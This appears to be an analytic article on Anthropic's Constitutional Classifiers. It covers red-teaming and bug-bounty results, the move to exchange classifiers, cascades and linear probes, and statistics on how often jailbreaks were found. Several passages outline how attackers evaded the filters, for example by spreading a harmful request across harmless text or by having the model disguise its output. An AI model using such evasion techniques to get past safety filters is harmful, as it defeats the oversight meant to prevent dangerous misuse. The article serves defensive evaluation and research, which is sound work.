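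The prototype survived more hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, but this doesn't show that it was stronger. By the rule of three, no successes in 4,720 hours is compatible with a success rate as high as one per 1,570 hours, which is well above the public attackers' rate of one per 3,700 hours.

The timing is also hard to interpret. Participants may have needed five days to learn the filter's weaknesses, or they may have tried harder after Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Anthropic eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners.

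Some conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and retrain the classifiers on new attacks. But a real attacker might have far longer than a week.

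### Reading the answer with the question

Anthropic continued to pay people to attack its filters, and in May 2025 it moved the bug bounty programme to those on its new Claude Opus 4 model (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe what further testing revealed and how they changed the design.

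The attacks exploited the way the two classifiers divided the work. Some spread a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking text so that the input classifier did not detect it. Others made the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not flag it. The attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The difference suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces the model's capability less.

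The output classifier read only the answer, so more training examples of the same kind could not have fixed it. Suppose the same answer about food flavourings appears in two conversations, one with a cook and one with someone using "flavouring" as a code word for a dangerous chemical. The classifier has to give both the same score, so at any threshold it will either block the cook or help the attacker. Cleaner labels or a larger model would not help, because the information needed to tell the two apart is in the request.

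The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the whole conversation. They needed no new training technique, because the standard input classifier also worked as an exchange classifier when it kept reading as the model wrote its answer. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. A weakness counted as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

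Context may explain only part of the difference. The older design used a smaller model to read answers, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 for everything, which increased the filter's computation by 50%. The two designs also protected different models. A fairer test of context would have used a model of the same size for the old output classifier. The argument about identical answers holds regardless of model size.

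### Cheap screening and a second classifier

To reduce computation, *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a cascade of two classifiers. A smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which can block them. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it doesn't block exchanges itself.

If the smaller classifier uses a third as much compute as the larger one and refers 10% of traffic to it, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounts for about 77% of that total. With newer models and more efficient software, the researchers cut total compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier uses.

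A cascade cannot catch an attack that its first stage lets through. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. An attacker can still look for inputs that the small classifier fails to flag or that the large classifier accepts.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. Like the Gemini probes, it reads activations that the protected model already computes. The researchers estimated that, on a comparable open model, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

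Training the probe raised the same problem as training the output classifier. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with identical sentences, so labelling every token in the first as harmful teaches the probe to suspect an innocent opening. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, then gave each position *t* a weight in the loss proportional to

exp(*z*ₜ/τ)

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a position scoring +3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one scoring −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer is expensive. Tests without the averaging or the weighting gave worse results.

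On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also beat combining two separate language models, probably because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with a language model's. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did almost as well for the combinations that included the probe. The attacks were written against earlier systems, so the test could not show how easily people would learn to fool the probe.

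In the finished system, the probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Ensembles and cascades are standard practice, and neither requires attack data for training. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% more computation if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

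### Do the discovery rates differ?

The table gives the results for all four designs. The last column shows high-risk findings per million queries, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Refusals of ordinary traffic | High-risk findings | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
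| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

Cost clearly fell, but discovery rates may not have. All four intervals overlap, and a true rate of 15 per million would fit every row. If the first and last designs were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. With so few findings, one more success against the final system would have doubled its rate and put it above the two designs before it.

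Combining the three newer designs gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had eight findings in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in their favour about 4% of the time. Confirming that the exchange classifier halved the rate would take about 2.2 million queries for each design, three times as many as the largest test in the table.

These calculations treat every query as independent, but one person who finds a weakness may use it in several successful reports. Before the two-stage test, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The sample questions and larger rewards probably made the later tests harder for the filters, but the new questions could have made them harder or easier.

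The claims about universal jailbreaks use different standards too. Four attacks on the older design and one on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. For the two-stage version, the researchers say only that no attack in the bounty programme got answers to all eight with detail similar to an unprotected model's, which is a harder standard for an attacker to meet. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system went about 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, even by the half-detail standard, but this result also covers only people in the bounty programme.

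The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the table, which the researchers rebuilt for these tests, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two-stage version refused less often than the final one.

### What the red-teamers contributed

The clearest contribution of red-teaming was to measure how long it took a person to find a strategy that worked repeatedly. Tests with generated attacks could not show this, though they suggested that the later 2025 system stopped more than 95% of attempts. Red-teamers also found faults that no test of the classifier alone would have revealed. One report on the prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that retraining the classifier would not have fixed.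 The error sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The evidence that the attacks are useful as training data is much weaker. Anthropic used automated attacks to train the prototype but dropped them for the later system, which still did well on unfamiliar generated attacks. The successor's developers apparently trained on some human attacks, since they tested the probe only on exchanges from people whose work was not in the training data. They do not report how much this helped, and they list better training data from automated red-teaming as future work.

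Anthropic had earlier tried training the language model itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded. In preliminary experiments, this training did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason the company turned to separate filters.

The exchange classifier is the clearest example of this. Red-teamers showed that the output classifier lacked information it needed, and the researchers fixed this by showing it the conversation. In principle, a designer could have found the problem without any attack by asking whether the same answer could be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. But the researchers had given reasonable arguments for the earlier design, and it had withstood thousands of hours of attempts. Further attacks gave them a specific reason to change it.

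### What outside testers found

Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own filters, although outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also attacked some versions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, and that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one model as in another released six months earlier.

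A 40-fold increase can still leave a short delay if, for example, it raises the time from ten minutes to just under seven hours. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers are experts who attack such systems for a living, so an amateur would probably need longer.

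A newer model may have a better filter, stronger safety training and closer monitoring, any of which could slow an attacker, so the comparison does not show which caused the improvement. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also says that protection still varies between companies. The results for Anthropic's filters may therefore not be typical of other developers' systems.
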